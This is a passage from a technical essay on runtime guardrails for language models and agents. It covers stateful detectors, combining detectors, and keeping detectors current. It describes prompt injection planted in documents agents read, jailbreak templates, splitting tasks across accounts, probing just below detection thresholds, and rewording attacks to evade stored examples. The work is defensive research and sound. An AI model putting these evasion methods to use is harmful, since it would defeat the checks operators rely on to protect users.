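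Since the last step is the assistant's reply, the guardrail has to hold it back until the check is done, so the user can't watch the words appear as the model writes them.

Agents suit this design better than chat does, because a tool call is easier to recognise than an intention. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write rules such as

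destructive(*a*) → earlier approved(*a*),

meaning that if action *a* destroys something, an approval for *a* must come before it in the agent's history. A rule that examined only the deletion itself couldn't tell whether anyone had approved it.

These rules help only if the history is complete. When Kekatos and colleagues applied theirs to recorded agent runs from public benchmarks, the records rarely included approvals. Without approvals, the rule flags every deletion, which requires no memory.

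The history also has to be trustworthy. Suppose a rule allows a payment only if the account number appeared earlier in the agent's history. An attacker who can add text to a document the agent reads can satisfy this rule by including an account number. Kekatos and colleagues prevented this by accepting an account number only from the lookup that was supposed to supply it. A detector with memory therefore needs to store each fact along with its source.

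### Where the guardrail keeps its memory

The detector doesn't have to store its own state. The core can keep it and pass it in with each message:

```
state = store.load(conversation_id)
verdict, state = detector.check(text, state)
store.save(conversation_id, state)
```

The detector returns the same verdict whenever it receives the same text and state, so developers can still test it alone and run it on any server. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for stateless policy engines, in which the operator keeps counters and timers in an outside store, such as the database Redis, and puts their current values into each request.

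With several servers, the order in which they read and update the total matters. Suppose the agent, whose daily limit is 500 credits, requests both transfers at the same moment, and a different server handles each one. Both servers load a total of 0, both approve, and 600 credits leave the account. To prevent this, the store has to treat the check and the update as one atomic operation, meaning that nothing can interrupt it. According to *Agent Control Protocol*, a stateless engine leaves this to the surrounding system.

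Another option is to send every message in a conversation to the same server, which keeps the state in its own memory. This is faster, but a restart erases the state. If the server then starts again from 0, the earlier messages of any attack in progress no longer count towards detecting it, and the operator may not notice because nothing has visibly failed.

Chat applications also let users edit an earlier message and continue from there, but a stored score would still include the replaced message. The core would have to save a score for each turn and return to the right one, or recalculate the score from the remaining transcript.

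Storage is rarely the obstacle to remembering a conversation. A running score is a single number. DeepContext's network has three layers of 2,048 numbers each, so at two bytes per number its state takes about 12 kilobytes per conversation, or 12 gigabytes for a million open conversations.

Deciding when to delete the state is harder, because chats often have no clear end and a user may return after a month. The formula for R decays the score with each message but not with time, so a user who stopped at 1.4 would return at 1.4. An operator could also halve the score for every day of silence. Attackers could use this to lower their scores too, but they would have to wait.

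Mishra and colleagues also recommend that a more detailed kind of memory fade over time. Their guardrail records which people, organisations and places the assistant has mentioned and how much it has revealed about each. To limit the size of this record, they suggest keeping the riskiest entries and the most recent ones. They acknowledge that a guardrail limited in this way can miss a name that comes up early and returns much later.

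A record like this is itself sensitive. A detector meant to stop the assistant from revealing too much about someone ends up holding a profile of that person. The operator has to protect that profile and probably delete it if the user deletes the conversation. A single number reveals much less, though a high score attached to a named employee could still do harm if a manager saw it.

Products can also store more than their detectors need. According to LiteLLM, Pillar can mask personal details before a message reaches the model, but it keeps the originals in its audit logs. Saving session data to Pillar's dashboard is a separate setting. An operator who turned on masking for privacy would need to find out who can read the audit logs and how long Pillar keeps them.

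### Whose history the guardrail remembers

If the guardrail stores a separate state for each conversation, a user can clear it by starting a new conversation. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) studies attackers who spread a harmful task over separate queries, and tests defences that monitor a user's whole stream of queries. Such defences require the operator to link the state to an account and keep it between conversations, which gives users less privacy.

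However, an account doesn't always correspond to one person. A class of thirty pupils may share a login, and if each asks for help with a different paragraph, a guardrail that treats them as one user might wrongly detect someone assembling an essay. Conversely, one pupil with several accounts could use each to request a different paragraph, and no account would look suspicious.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that better analysis of requests can't fully stop people from splitting a task across accounts. For example, three accounts might each ask for one paragraph of an essay. They could belong to three pupils who never meet, or to one pupil who joins the paragraphs together. If the requests, their timing and everything else the service can observe are identical, any guardrail must treat the two cases alike, so it will either let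 the essay through or refuse three honest pupils.

The proof applies only when the service has no way to link the accounts. In practice, similar wording or timing often suggests a link, although it can also connect unrelated people. Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs something beyond the requests, such as reliable evidence of identity, a cost for opening new accounts or control over how people use the answers. Each of these has drawbacks for ordinary users. Identity checks, for example, would shut out people who need to ask a question anonymously.

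### A tracker for near misses

The open-source filter prompt-shield uses per-user memory more narrowly, to detect attackers who are testing what it will accept. They may send many variations that score just below a detector's threshold. One near miss means little, but a long run of them from the same source suggests probing.

According to the project's page on PyPI, the tracker counts a scan as a near miss if it scores within 0.15 of the threshold, so between 0.55 and 0.70 at the default setting. It then updates a moving average for each source,

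mₜ = (1 − α) × mₜ₋₁ + α × nₜ,

where nₜ is 1 for a near miss and 0 otherwise, and α sets how much the latest scan counts. With α = 0.1, for instance, five near misses in a row would raise the average from 0 to 0.41. Once it exceeds 0.40, prompt-shield lowers the threshold for that source from 0.70 to 0.60 and sends the operator an alert. The threshold returns to normal after a period without near misses.

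The only evidence that the tracker works is the project's own test. A simulated attacker sends ten messages that score 0.65, and all of them pass. The eleventh scores 0.63, which would normally pass too, but the tracker has lowered the threshold, so prompt-shield blocks it. A message with the same score from another source still gets through. The test shows that the code does what its developer intended, but it doesn't measure how often real attackers behave like this or how many harmless users the lower threshold would block.

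The tracker would probably not have caught the attacker who escalated from 0.3 to 0.6, because only the last of those five messages was a near miss. It could also penalise a pharmacist whose ordinary questions regularly score 0.65, since prompt-shield would allow them at first and then begin to refuse them. If an application identifies sources by network address, one person's probing could lower the threshold for everyone in the same office. The tracker is off by default, so an operator can first check a sample of past traffic to see which users it would have affected.

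## What each extra detector adds and what it costs

An extra detector is worth running if the attacks that only it catches matter more than the harmless messages that only it blocks, plus the time and computing power it uses. The false alarms are the easiest part to estimate. Suppose a guardrail blocks a message whenever any detector flags it, so a harmless message gets through only if every detector passes it. If detector *i* wrongly flags a share fᵢ of harmless messages and the detectors' errors are independent, the combined false positive rate is

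F = 1 − ∏(1 − fᵢ).

The table shows what would happen if a guardrail with 33 detectors, the number prompt-shield has for inputs, received a million messages a day, one in a thousand of them hostile.

| False positive rate of each detector | Combined rate | False alarms per day | Attacks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.2% | about 32,400 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 28% | about 282,000 | 1,000 |

Even if the guardrail caught every attack, 97% of the messages it blocked in the better case would be harmless.

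To keep the combined false alarm rate at 0.1%, each of the 33 detectors could wrongly flag only about 3 harmless messages in 100,000. A tester could be 95% confident that a detector met this limit if it flagged none of 100,000 harmless test messages, but a test on a few hundred messages would provide almost no evidence.

The operator can reduce false alarms by running each detector only where it is relevant. If each message reached eight of the 33 detectors, and each had a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the combined rate would be 0.8%. Some detectors could write to a log without blocking anything. The operator could also block only when at least two detectors agree, which would cut the 3.2% rate to about 0.05% if errors were independent. However, this would let through any attack that only one detector recognises, and catching those is the main reason to have specialised detectors.

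### Overlap between detectors

The same formula applies to missed attacks. Suppose several detectors look for the same kind of attack, and each catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. With independent errors and the same traffic as before, the results would be:

| Number of detectors | Attacks caught | False alarms | Extra false alarms for each extra attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
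| 1 | 800 | 9,990 | 12 |
| 2 | 960 | 19,900 | 62 |
| 3 | 992 | 29,700 | 306 |
| 4 | 998 | 39,400 | about 1,500 |

Each new detector helps only by catching attacks that the others missed, so the gain shrinks quickly. False alarms keep growing at almost the same rate, because the earlier detectors have flagged very few of the harmless messages.

Detectors for different threats don't have this problem, but each can add at most the share of attacks it is meant to catch. If 2% of attacks try to extract the system prompt, a detector that never misses one would catch 20 of the 1,000 attacks. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would also flag almost 10,000 harmless messages. A specialised detector therefore needs a much lower false positive rate than a general one. Some can achieve this easily. For example, a rule that matches the format of a provider's access keys will rarely match anything else.

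In practice, errors are seldom independent. Two classifiers trained on the same public data will probably miss some of the same unfamiliar attacks, and a student's harmless question about how prompt injection works might set off both. For two detectors that each have recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, running both instead of one adds

extra recall = (1 − ρₐ) × *r*(1 − *r*)

extra false positive rate = (1 − ρₕ) × *f*(1 − *f*),

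where ρₐ is the correlation between their errors on attacks and ρₕ is the correlation on harmless messages. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the detectors always make the same ones.

With *r* = 80% and *f* = 1%, a second detector with independent errors adds 16 points of recall and about 1 point of false positives. If both correlations are 0.5, both gains halve, to 8 points and about half a point. But if the correlation is 0.9 on attacks and 0 on harmless messages, the detector adds only 1.6 points of recall and still adds the full point of false positives. The best detector to add is one that catches attacks the existing detector misses but raises false alarms on the same harmless messages.

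The estimate of 3.2% for 33 detectors is close to the worst case. If no two detectors flagged the same harmless message, the combined rate would be 3.3%, and if they all flagged the same ones, it would be 0.1%. Correlation can therefore make false alarms much rarer than the formula predicts, but only slightly more common. The estimate for recall can be too high or too low, because two detectors that each catch 80% of attacks could together catch anywhere from 80% to 100%.

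### Delay and computing cost

*How much latency do runtime AI guardrails add?* (2026), by the AI security vendor Akto, gives rough delays of under 10 milliseconds for pattern rules, tens of milliseconds for small classifiers, and hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds for LLM judges. Suppose a guardrail has one of each, taking 5, 50 and 2,000 milliseconds.

| How the detectors run | Delay |
|---|---|
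| One after another | 5 + 50 + 2,000 = 2,055 ms |
| In parallel | 2,000 ms |
| In stages, with the judge reading 5% of messages | 5 + 50 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 155 ms on average |

Running the detectors in parallel saves very little time here because the judge takes much longer than the others. It would help far more with ten classifiers that took 50 milliseconds each, cutting the delay from 500 milliseconds to 50. But if ten remote detectors each independently took more than half a second on 1% of messages, then 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of messages would wait that long.

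Running detectors in sequence and stopping at the first block saves almost no time on ordinary traffic, since 999 messages in 1,000 are harmless and have to pass every check. A staged guardrail saves time because its early detectors can clear a message as well as block it. The average wait is 155 milliseconds, but one user in twenty still waits more than two seconds.

Staging also changes the error arithmetic. Suppose the first detector sends 95% of attacks and 5% of harmless messages to a judge, and the judge then blocks 90% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless messages it reads. If only the judge can block and the errors are independent, the rates multiply:

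recall = 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

false positive rate = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%.

On a million messages, this guardrail would catch 855 attacks and raise about 500 false alarms. If both detectors checked every message and either could block it, they would catch 995 attacks but raise about 59,400 false alarms. Anthropic uses similar screening, with a low-compute probe followed by a larger classifier. The drawback is that the judge never checks an attack that the first detector clears, so a better judge can't make up for a poor first detector.

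Extra detectors also use computing power. In a speed test by prompt-shield's developer, reported on the project's PyPI page, prompt-shield handled 555 messages a second, while four trained classifiers handled between 10 and 15 each. At those speeds, a million messages would take prompt-shield half an hour and a single classifier between 18 and 28 hours. An operator with a million messages a day would therefore need roughly one machine like the developer's for each classifier. The 555 figure presumably covers only prompt-shield's pattern rules, because its optional classifier was one of the four and handled 15 messages a second on its own.

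A newer type of model, called a decision model, may avoid most of this extra processing. It reads a text together with several written questions and returns a probability for each possible answer, without generating any text. It answers all the questions in one pass, so an extra question adds little processing. A developer could add a detector by writing one more question.

In *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, the email security company Abnormal tested 36 decision models and four configurations of leading LLMs on 1,985 synthetic emails modelled on its hardest real cases. Each model answered three questions about every email. Abnormal measured how many attacks each model caught when 99% of its alarms had to be correct. Most models caught only a small fraction of the attacks. OpenAI's Decisions API did much better, catching most of what a leading LLM caught, at a fraction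 of the cost and delay.

These emails were unusually difficult, so the models would probably do better on ordinary mail. But if only one message in a thousand is hostile, a detector that catches every attack must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless message in 100,000 to reach 99% precision. Each extra question still produces its own false alarms, even though decision models make it much cheaper to ask.

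### Meta's test of two scanners together

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested LlamaFirewall's scanners separately and together on AgentDojo. In this benchmark, agents do everyday tasks such as handling email and making bank payments, and some of the material they read contains instructions planted by an attacker.

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
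| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

The two scanners together stopped more attacks than either one alone, so each catches some attacks that the other misses. They still overlap somewhat. PromptGuard let through 43% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and AlignmentCheck let through 16%. If those misses had been independent, about 1.2% of all attacks would have succeeded against both scanners, but 1.75% did.

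How much PromptGuard, a small classifier, helps depends heavily on what else is running. By itself, it reduced the attack success rate by 10.1 points. When Meta added it to AlignmentCheck, it reduced the rate by only another 1.15 points, but it also lowered task completion by only 0.4 points, so adding it still seems worthwhile.

AlignmentCheck is a harder choice. Adding it to PromptGuard reduced successful attacks from 7.5% to 1.75%, but task completion fell from 47.0% to 42.7%, so the agent completed about 9% fewer tasks. If those rates held across a million tasks, 1,000 of which contained an attack, AlignmentCheck would prevent about 58 successful attacks and leave about 43,000 more tasks unfinished. This might be acceptable for an agent that can move money out of a bank account, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

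Meta tested its own product, with only two scanners, on a fixed set of attacks. The test doesn't show whether a third or a tenth detector would add anything.

### Adding one detector to prompt-shield

The developer of prompt-shield measured the effect of adding a single detector to a set of 26. The new detector uses the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find similar stretches in two strands of DNA. In prompt-shield, it compares the words of a message with known attack phrases. In its basic form, the algorithm fills in a table of scores, where the score for word *i* of the message and word *j* of the attack phrase is

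H(*i*, *j*) = max{0, H(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + s(*i*, *j*), H(*i* − 1, *j*) − *g*, H(*i*, *j* − 1) − *g*}.

Here s(*i*, *j*) is high if the two words match, and *g* is a penalty for skipping a word. The highest score in the table measures how closely the best-matching part of the message resembles the attack phrase. The version in prompt-shield also gives credit for synonyms, so it can recognise a reworded attack that an exact pattern would miss.

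The developer ran the filter with and without this detector on five public datasets and published the results on PyPI:

| Dataset | Prompts | Change in recall (points) | Change in false positive rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset prompt injections | 116 | +21.7 | 0 |
| NotInject (harmless only) | 339 | – | +2.95 |
| LLMail-Inject | 1,000 | +0.2 | 0 |
| AgentHarm | 352 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentDojo | 132 | +2.9 | +3.1 |

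The developer calls the first result a strong win and the second a regression. NotInject consists of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks, and the new detector flagged ten more of them. The developer plans to fix this by raising the detector's threshold from 0.60 to 0.63.

The deepset percentages are consistent with 60 attacks, of which the filter caught one without the new detector and 14 with it. That is a real improvement, but the filter still missed 46. The unchanged false positive rate doesn't rule out new false positives, because the set has only 56 harmless prompts. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of such prompts would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 56. On AgentDojo, the percentages are consistent with the filter catching one more attack and flagging three more harmless tasks.

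If all attacks resembled deepset's and all harmless messages resembled NotInject's, the new detector would catch 217 more attacks in a million messages and raise about 29,500 more false alarms. Ordinary messages look much less suspicious than NotInject's, so the real number of false alarms is probably far lower, but these tests can't show how much lower.

The developer also ran the comparison with prompt-shield's trained classifier switched off, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier already catches the same attacks. In another test on the deepset data, the classifier alone caught 22 of the 60 attacks, and prompt-shield's rules and classifier together also caught 22. If that test included the new detector, the detector added nothing to the classifier. If the test was older, the classifier may already catch all, some or none of the 13 extra attacks. An operator who already runs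 the classifier could therefore gain anything from 0 to 21.7 points.

A further test shows that different types of detector can miss the same attacks. It used 200 injections, made by inserting five attack instructions into eight ordinary prompts in five different ways. The filter caught all 80 injections that included an explicit command to disregard earlier instructions, but only 48 of the other 120. Switching on the classifier did not change these totals. However, the sample is less varied than its size suggests, because it contains only five attack instructions. The filter caught 16 of 40 injections for each of the three methods without that command, as we would expect if it recognised two of the five instructions wherever they appeared.

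The classifier could also raise many more false alarms. When it ran alone on NotInject, it wrongly flagged 147 of the 339 prompts (43%). The developer reports only three false alarms for prompt-shield, so they presumably tested it without the classifier or with a much higher classifier threshold. An operator who switched on the classifier could get very different results from the published ones.

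### Rankings that change with the setting

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (May 2026) found that the same detectors do not do well everywhere, which makes choosing them harder. The researchers trained several detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on three kinds of unfamiliar data. The first set mixed harmful requests with everyday instructions, the second mixed injections with NotInject's suspicious-looking harmless prompts, and the third was a larger, standard injection benchmark. They also tested LLM Guard's injection scanner without retraining it. That scanner uses the same Protect AI classifier as prompt-shield.

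The table gives recall when each detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are small language models that the researchers fine-tuned as classifiers. The structural rules check for signs such as an attempt to imitate the system prompt.

| Detector | Harmful requests | Injections and suspicious-looking harmless prompts | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 27.8% | 54.5% | 15.5% |
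| Word frequencies plus flags for attack phrases | 27.2% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| RoBERTa | 58.3% | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| RoBERTa plus structural rules | 58.8% | 44.5% | 30.5% |
| DeBERTa | 52.2% | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| LLM Guard's scanner | 20.6% | 0.3% | 33.3% |

A different detector did best in each column. LLM Guard's scanner led on the standard injections, but it caught only one attack in 339 when the harmless prompts looked suspicious. DeBERTa's lead in the middle column is uncertain because its recall there varied widely across three training runs.

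The ranking also depends on the measure. In the middle column's setting, the simple word-frequency detector had a higher F1 score than DeBERTa (0.81 against 0.73, averaged over attacks and harmless prompts), but DeBERTa caught more attacks at a 5% false positive rate. DeBERTa would therefore be the better of the two for a team that can accept a false positive rate of at most 5%.

Extra signals sometimes made detection worse. Adding flags for typical attack phrases to the word-frequency detector cut its recall from 54.5% to 4.7% on the data with suspicious-looking harmless prompts. The harmless prompts contain the same phrases, so the flags raised their scores too. The flags were part of one model, but a separate detector that blocked on the same phrases would probably have the same weakness.

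Combining RoBERTa with the structural rules is closer to adding a detector, since the researchers left RoBERTa unchanged and merged its output with the rules' findings. On the same data, adding the rules raised recall from 11.1% to 27.9% at a false positive rate of 1%, but lowered it from 56.9% to 53.2% at a rate of 10%. Whether the rules help can therefore depend on how many false alarms the operator will accept. On the standard injections, the rules made little difference.

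Even these results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the test data scores to set the thresholds for 1%, 5% and 10% false positive rates, whereas an operator has to choose a threshold before the traffic arrives. A 5% false positive rate would also mean almost 50,000 false alarms in a million messages.

The study is a good reason to make the detectors in modular guardrails easy to replace, because a hospital and a software company may need different ones. But it gives little support for running all of them at once, and it shows that a detector's published score doesn't reliably predict what it would add elsewhere.

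Earlier research cited in the same study found that detectors also often fail against attackers who study them and adapt. A test on a fixed set of attacks is therefore likely to overstate how well a stack of detectors works, especially if one rewording can defeat several of them. Layers are more useful when they fail for different reasons. Kim and colleagues argue that to secure an agent, developers have to consider the whole system and not just defend individual components. For example, an operator could combine text detectors with a limit on how much money the agent can transfer, since the limit still holds when every detector misses the attack.

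### Measuring what each detector adds

To settle whether a long list of detectors is worthwhile, developers need evidence from live traffic about how many attacks and false alarms each detector adds to the rest of the set. An operator could collect it in four steps:

1. Run every detector on the same messages in a mode that records verdicts without blocking, and turn off early stopping so that each detector reads everything relevant to it.
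2. For each detector, find the messages that it alone flagged.
3. Have people label a random sample of these as attacks or harmless messages, without telling them which detector raised the alarm.
4. Multiply up from the sample to estimate how many attacks and false alarms would disappear if the operator removed that detector.

This takes fairly little labelling. If 33 detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless messages and their errors are independent, each detector would be the only one to flag about 970 of every million harmless messages. Labelling a few hundred of the messages that only one detector flagged, for each detector, would give a reasonable estimate. An attack that every detector missed doesn't affect the comparison between them, so the operator would need to estimate the number of missed attacks only to convert the counts into recall.

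Testing detectors by removing one at a time can be misleading when two are nearly identical. Each would appear to add nothing, because the other catches the same attacks, but removing both could leave a large gap. The operator should therefore remove the least useful detector, recalculate the results for the rest, and repeat. Detectors for rare threats also need a longer trial, because one for an attack that occurs twice a month will look useless after a week.

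Several operators would have to run the same detectors, because one company's traffic isn't enough to answer a general question. Each could follow the same labelling instructions, run the detectors on its own systems and publish only the counts, without sharing private conversations.

The trial could also compare the whole set with a single guard model. The operator would run both on the same traffic and adjust the guard model's threshold until it raised as many false alarms as the set. People would then label a sample of the messages on which the two disagreed, and the operator could see which caught more attacks and how much delay each added.

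## Whether updates can keep pace with new attacks

Attackers abandon methods that stop working and try new ones, so an operator who measures what each detector adds will have to measure it again. A set of small detectors and a single guard model both lose accuracy as attacks change, and the faster attacks change, the more often the operator has to update them.

### How fast a fixed detector decays

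In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of labelled messages and tested it on the next nine months. Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. The detector, a 3-billion-parameter language model, missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% by the end, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

If an assistant received a million messages a day and 1,000 of them were attacks, the number of missed attacks would rise from 2 a day to 55. The detector would still catch most attacks after nine months, but people share jailbreaks that work, so the few that get through can spread quickly.

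These figures come partly from a simulation. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks derive from only 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Piet and colleagues used archived vote counts to draw ten templates for each day, favouring templates that were popular or quickly gaining votes, and added a different harmful request to each one. The result reflects what the site's users liked, which may differ from what attackers sent. Popular templates also appear many times, so the rate of decay depends heavily on how the detector handles a few dozen texts.

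The data are also old and cover only attacks that fit in a single message. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to evade it. Attackers who tried to evade it would probably make a fixed detector decay faster, so 5.5% may be a low estimate for a product that people are determined to break.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Regularly retraining the detector would help, but labelling every message by hand would take far too long. Piet and colleagues tried self-training, which needs human labels only for the first month. Each week, the current detector labels the new messages. The developers add these to the training data as if the labels were correct, train a new detector on everything collected so far, and use it for the following week.

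| Detector | Jailbreaks caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.7% |

Self-training, in which the current detector labels new examples to train the next one, cut missed attacks from about 4% to 0.3%, as good a result as with human labels. It worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so a new one usually resembled older ones closely enough for the current detector to label it correctly.

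When people labelled only the first week of messages, self-training did worse than leaving the detector fixed, with no updates. At a 1% false positive rate, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, the fixed one 98.0% and the one retrained on human labels 99.8%. Retraining monthly instead of weekly lowered the self-trained detector's rate to 96.7%. Piet and colleagues ran each variant only once, so the half-point difference between the self-trained and fixed detectors could be chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the 2.3-point gap between self-training and human labels.

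Using less data to reduce the work of retraining also lowered the detection rate. A detector that started with a full month of human labels and then self-trained on all the data caught 99.8% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. Self-training on only the half of the data it was least sure about reduced this to 97.8%, presumably because those are the messages it most often labels wrongly.

Self-training may also work less well on ordinary traffic, where attacks are rarer. In this dataset, about one message in six is a jailbreak. A detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would label about 20 harmless queries as jailbreaks, alongside nearly 3,900 real ones. If only one message in a thousand were an attack, the detector would flag about 997 jailbreaks and 999 harmless messages in every million. Half of the examples labelled as jailbreaks in the next detector's training data would then be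 harmless, so retraining could make false alarms permanent. An operator could prevent this by having people check the roughly 2,000 flagged messages per million before using them for training.

### Attacks unlike the training data

Self-training fails when a new attack is so unfamiliar that the detector labels it harmless, because the next detector then trains on the wrong label. Piet and colleagues tested this with two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG, in which software searches for text that overcomes a model's refusals. The self-trained detector, which had never seen either kind, caught 10% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 14% of the successful GCG attacks.

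The drop can be just as sudden in a widely used guard model. In a small test in *AdaptiveGuard*, Meta's Llama Guard blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% when the researchers disguised the same requests in three different ways.

To find unfamiliar attacks, Piet and colleagues developed active monitoring, which looks at what a message does to a model instead of how the message is worded:

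1. A moderation service checks the assistant's reply. If the reply is harmless, the process stops.
2. A language model separates the user's message into the harmful request and the text around it, which may be a reusable jailbreak.
3. The system combines that text with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a small test model.
4. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the text as a jailbreak.

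Counting kinds of harm rather than harmful replies avoids a common overcounting mistake. With some long prompts, the test model ignores the new request and answers the original one every time. All ten replies are then harmful in the same way, so they count as one.

Active monitoring caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG attacks. It needs no training on past attacks, so new wording alone doesn't make it less accurate. On the main dataset, though, it did worse than the self-trained detector, catching 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. It also misses attacks designed for a single request, because these stop working when the request changes.

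This method would be a poor way to block messages because it needs the assistant's reply and then ten more model calls. At a 1% false positive rate, it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms in a million messages. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for an analyst, who could then add the real ones to the detector's training data.

Developers can also search for new attacks themselves. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a guard model that trains continuously on attacks from an automated attacker, which keeps changing its methods. The guard model's average recall on nine safety benchmarks was 95.0%. Recall does not measure false alarms, and an automated attacker may not produce the same attacks as people.

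### From a new attack to an update

Once an operator knows about an attack, they can add protection in several ways. The times below are rough estimates that leave out testing and release.

| Type of update | Time to prepare | What it can catch | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pattern rule | Minutes to hours | The wordings that the rule describes | Attackers change the wording |
| Stored example | Seconds | Messages similar to the example | It blocks harmless messages that look similar |
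| Fine-tuning on generated variants | Hours | Many altered forms of the attack | Other verdicts may change too |
| Automatic training on unusual messages | Seconds | More attacks of the same kind | The detector learns to treat anything unusual as hostile |

Storing examples of attacks is the quickest way to extend a guardrail beyond exact wordings. Like Rebuff before it, prompt-shield has such a store, called a vault. According to PyPI, whenever prompt-shield detects an attack, it saves an embedding of the message, and by default it flags later messages whose similarity to a stored attack reaches 0.75. It can't save attacks that every detector missed, though operators can partly make up for this by importing lists of threats from other users. The developer's published tests don't measure the vault separately, so it is unclear how much it improves detection.

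*GuardrailAgent* tests a more elaborate version with three stores. In the main tests, these held about 2,400 jailbreak prompts, summaries of 30 research papers on attacks, and about 900 replies to successful jailbreaks. The guardrail first compares a user's message with the most similar stored prompts. If none is close enough, a language model checks whether the message uses a method from the summaries. A separate check on the assistant's output uses the stored replies.

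GuardrailAgent regularly searches for new datasets and papers to add. When its check on replies catches a jailbreak that its check on messages missed, it also adds that message to its store. In one experiment, the researchers emptied the stores and allowed only this second kind of update. The share of jailbreaks that the message check caught rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts.

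Storing past attacks worked very well against those that reuse a fixed template, because the copies closely resemble each other. It worked much less well against PAIR and TAP, in which a language model keeps rewriting the attack. GuardrailAgent also can't learn from attacks that both checks miss. With the stores full, the check on replies caught only 15.9% of the successful jailbreaks that had got past the check on messages, so the other 84.1% would add nothing to the store.

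The researchers also had a language model reword 1,440 attacks, for up to 20 rounds each, to make them less like the stored prompts. By the end, about 16% no longer resembled a stored prompt, but only 3.3% of the 1,440 also got past the summaries, compared with 6.9% of the original attacks. The share that succeeded against the assistant fell from 4.9% to 1.4%, perhaps because rewording weakened the attacks. These results are encouraging, but the rewording targeted only the stored prompts, and an attacker who tried to beat the whole guardrail might do better.

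The main weakness of a store is that a bad entry can cause harmless requests to be blocked. GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, a rate that would produce 16,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. One of the flagged prompts asked for a debugging exercise for interns, and its closest match in the store was a harmless request for a coding tutor that someone had put in a public collection of jailbreaks. Another asked for a day's sightseeing in Rome and matched an ordinary request for a travel plan. No one reviews what GuardrailAgent adds, so errors in public datasets carry over into the guardrail.

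### Learning from one example

*Rapid Response* introduced the use of a language model to turn a few observed jailbreaks into many similar ones. The researchers chose six kinds of attack, including the multi-turn attack Crescendo, and gave each defence one or a few successful examples of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variants for each kind. The researchers tested the defences on new attacks of the same form and on altered forms that they had kept out of the examples.

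The best defence fine-tuned a guard model on the variants. With one example of each kind of attack, it cut the success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same form and by 93.6% for altered ones. If half the attacks had succeeded before, about 0.2% and 3.2% would succeed afterwards. Without the variants, 12% of attacks succeeded on average across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when the guard model trained on the full set.

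The same experiment compares retraining with adding rules. One defence used a language model to write regular expressions that matched the variants but not a set of harmless prompts. After one example, these rules cut the success rate of attacks of the same form by a factor of more than 15. When the attacks changed form, the rules lost much more of their effect than the fine-tuned guard model did. This suggests using a rule as a temporary fix while the guard model is being retrained.

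All five defences in the experiment refused more harmless queries after the update. The fine-tuned guard model had the smallest increase, but its training included harmless queries from the same collection as the test, which probably helped.

*Rapid Response* also assumes that someone can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, so the results don't show what would happen if attackers studied the updated guard model. A quick repair is useful only if the first few successful attacks do limited damage. It may be enough when an attacker has to repeat an attack for weeks to do harm, but not when a single answer can cause serious harm.

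### Updates triggered by unusual messages

*AdaptiveGuard* describes a guardrail that starts an update by itself when it sees an unusual message. It uses a small model with 137 million parameters, which represents each message *x* as a list of numbers f(*x*). The system then measures how far that list is from a typical harmless message and from a typical harmful one, and takes the smaller distance:

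d(*x*) = min over *c* of √[(f(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(*x*) − μ_c)].

Here *c* is either "harmless" or "harmful", μ_c is the average for that group, and Σ records how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. With only one number, the distance is the number of standard deviations between a message and the average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a message at 16 has a distance of 3. If the standard deviation is 6, the same message has a distance of 1, which is not unusual. AdaptiveGuard starts an update when a message's distance is greater than that of 99% of its training messages.

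Researchers tested how quickly AdaptiveGuard and Llama Guard adapt to ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they updated each model with one attack prompt at a time and tested it on 50 others after every update. AdaptiveGuard needed between 2 and 38 updates to reach its best result, with a median of 2, while Llama Guard needed between 4 and 44, with a median of 4. Each update took AdaptiveGuard about 0.6 seconds.

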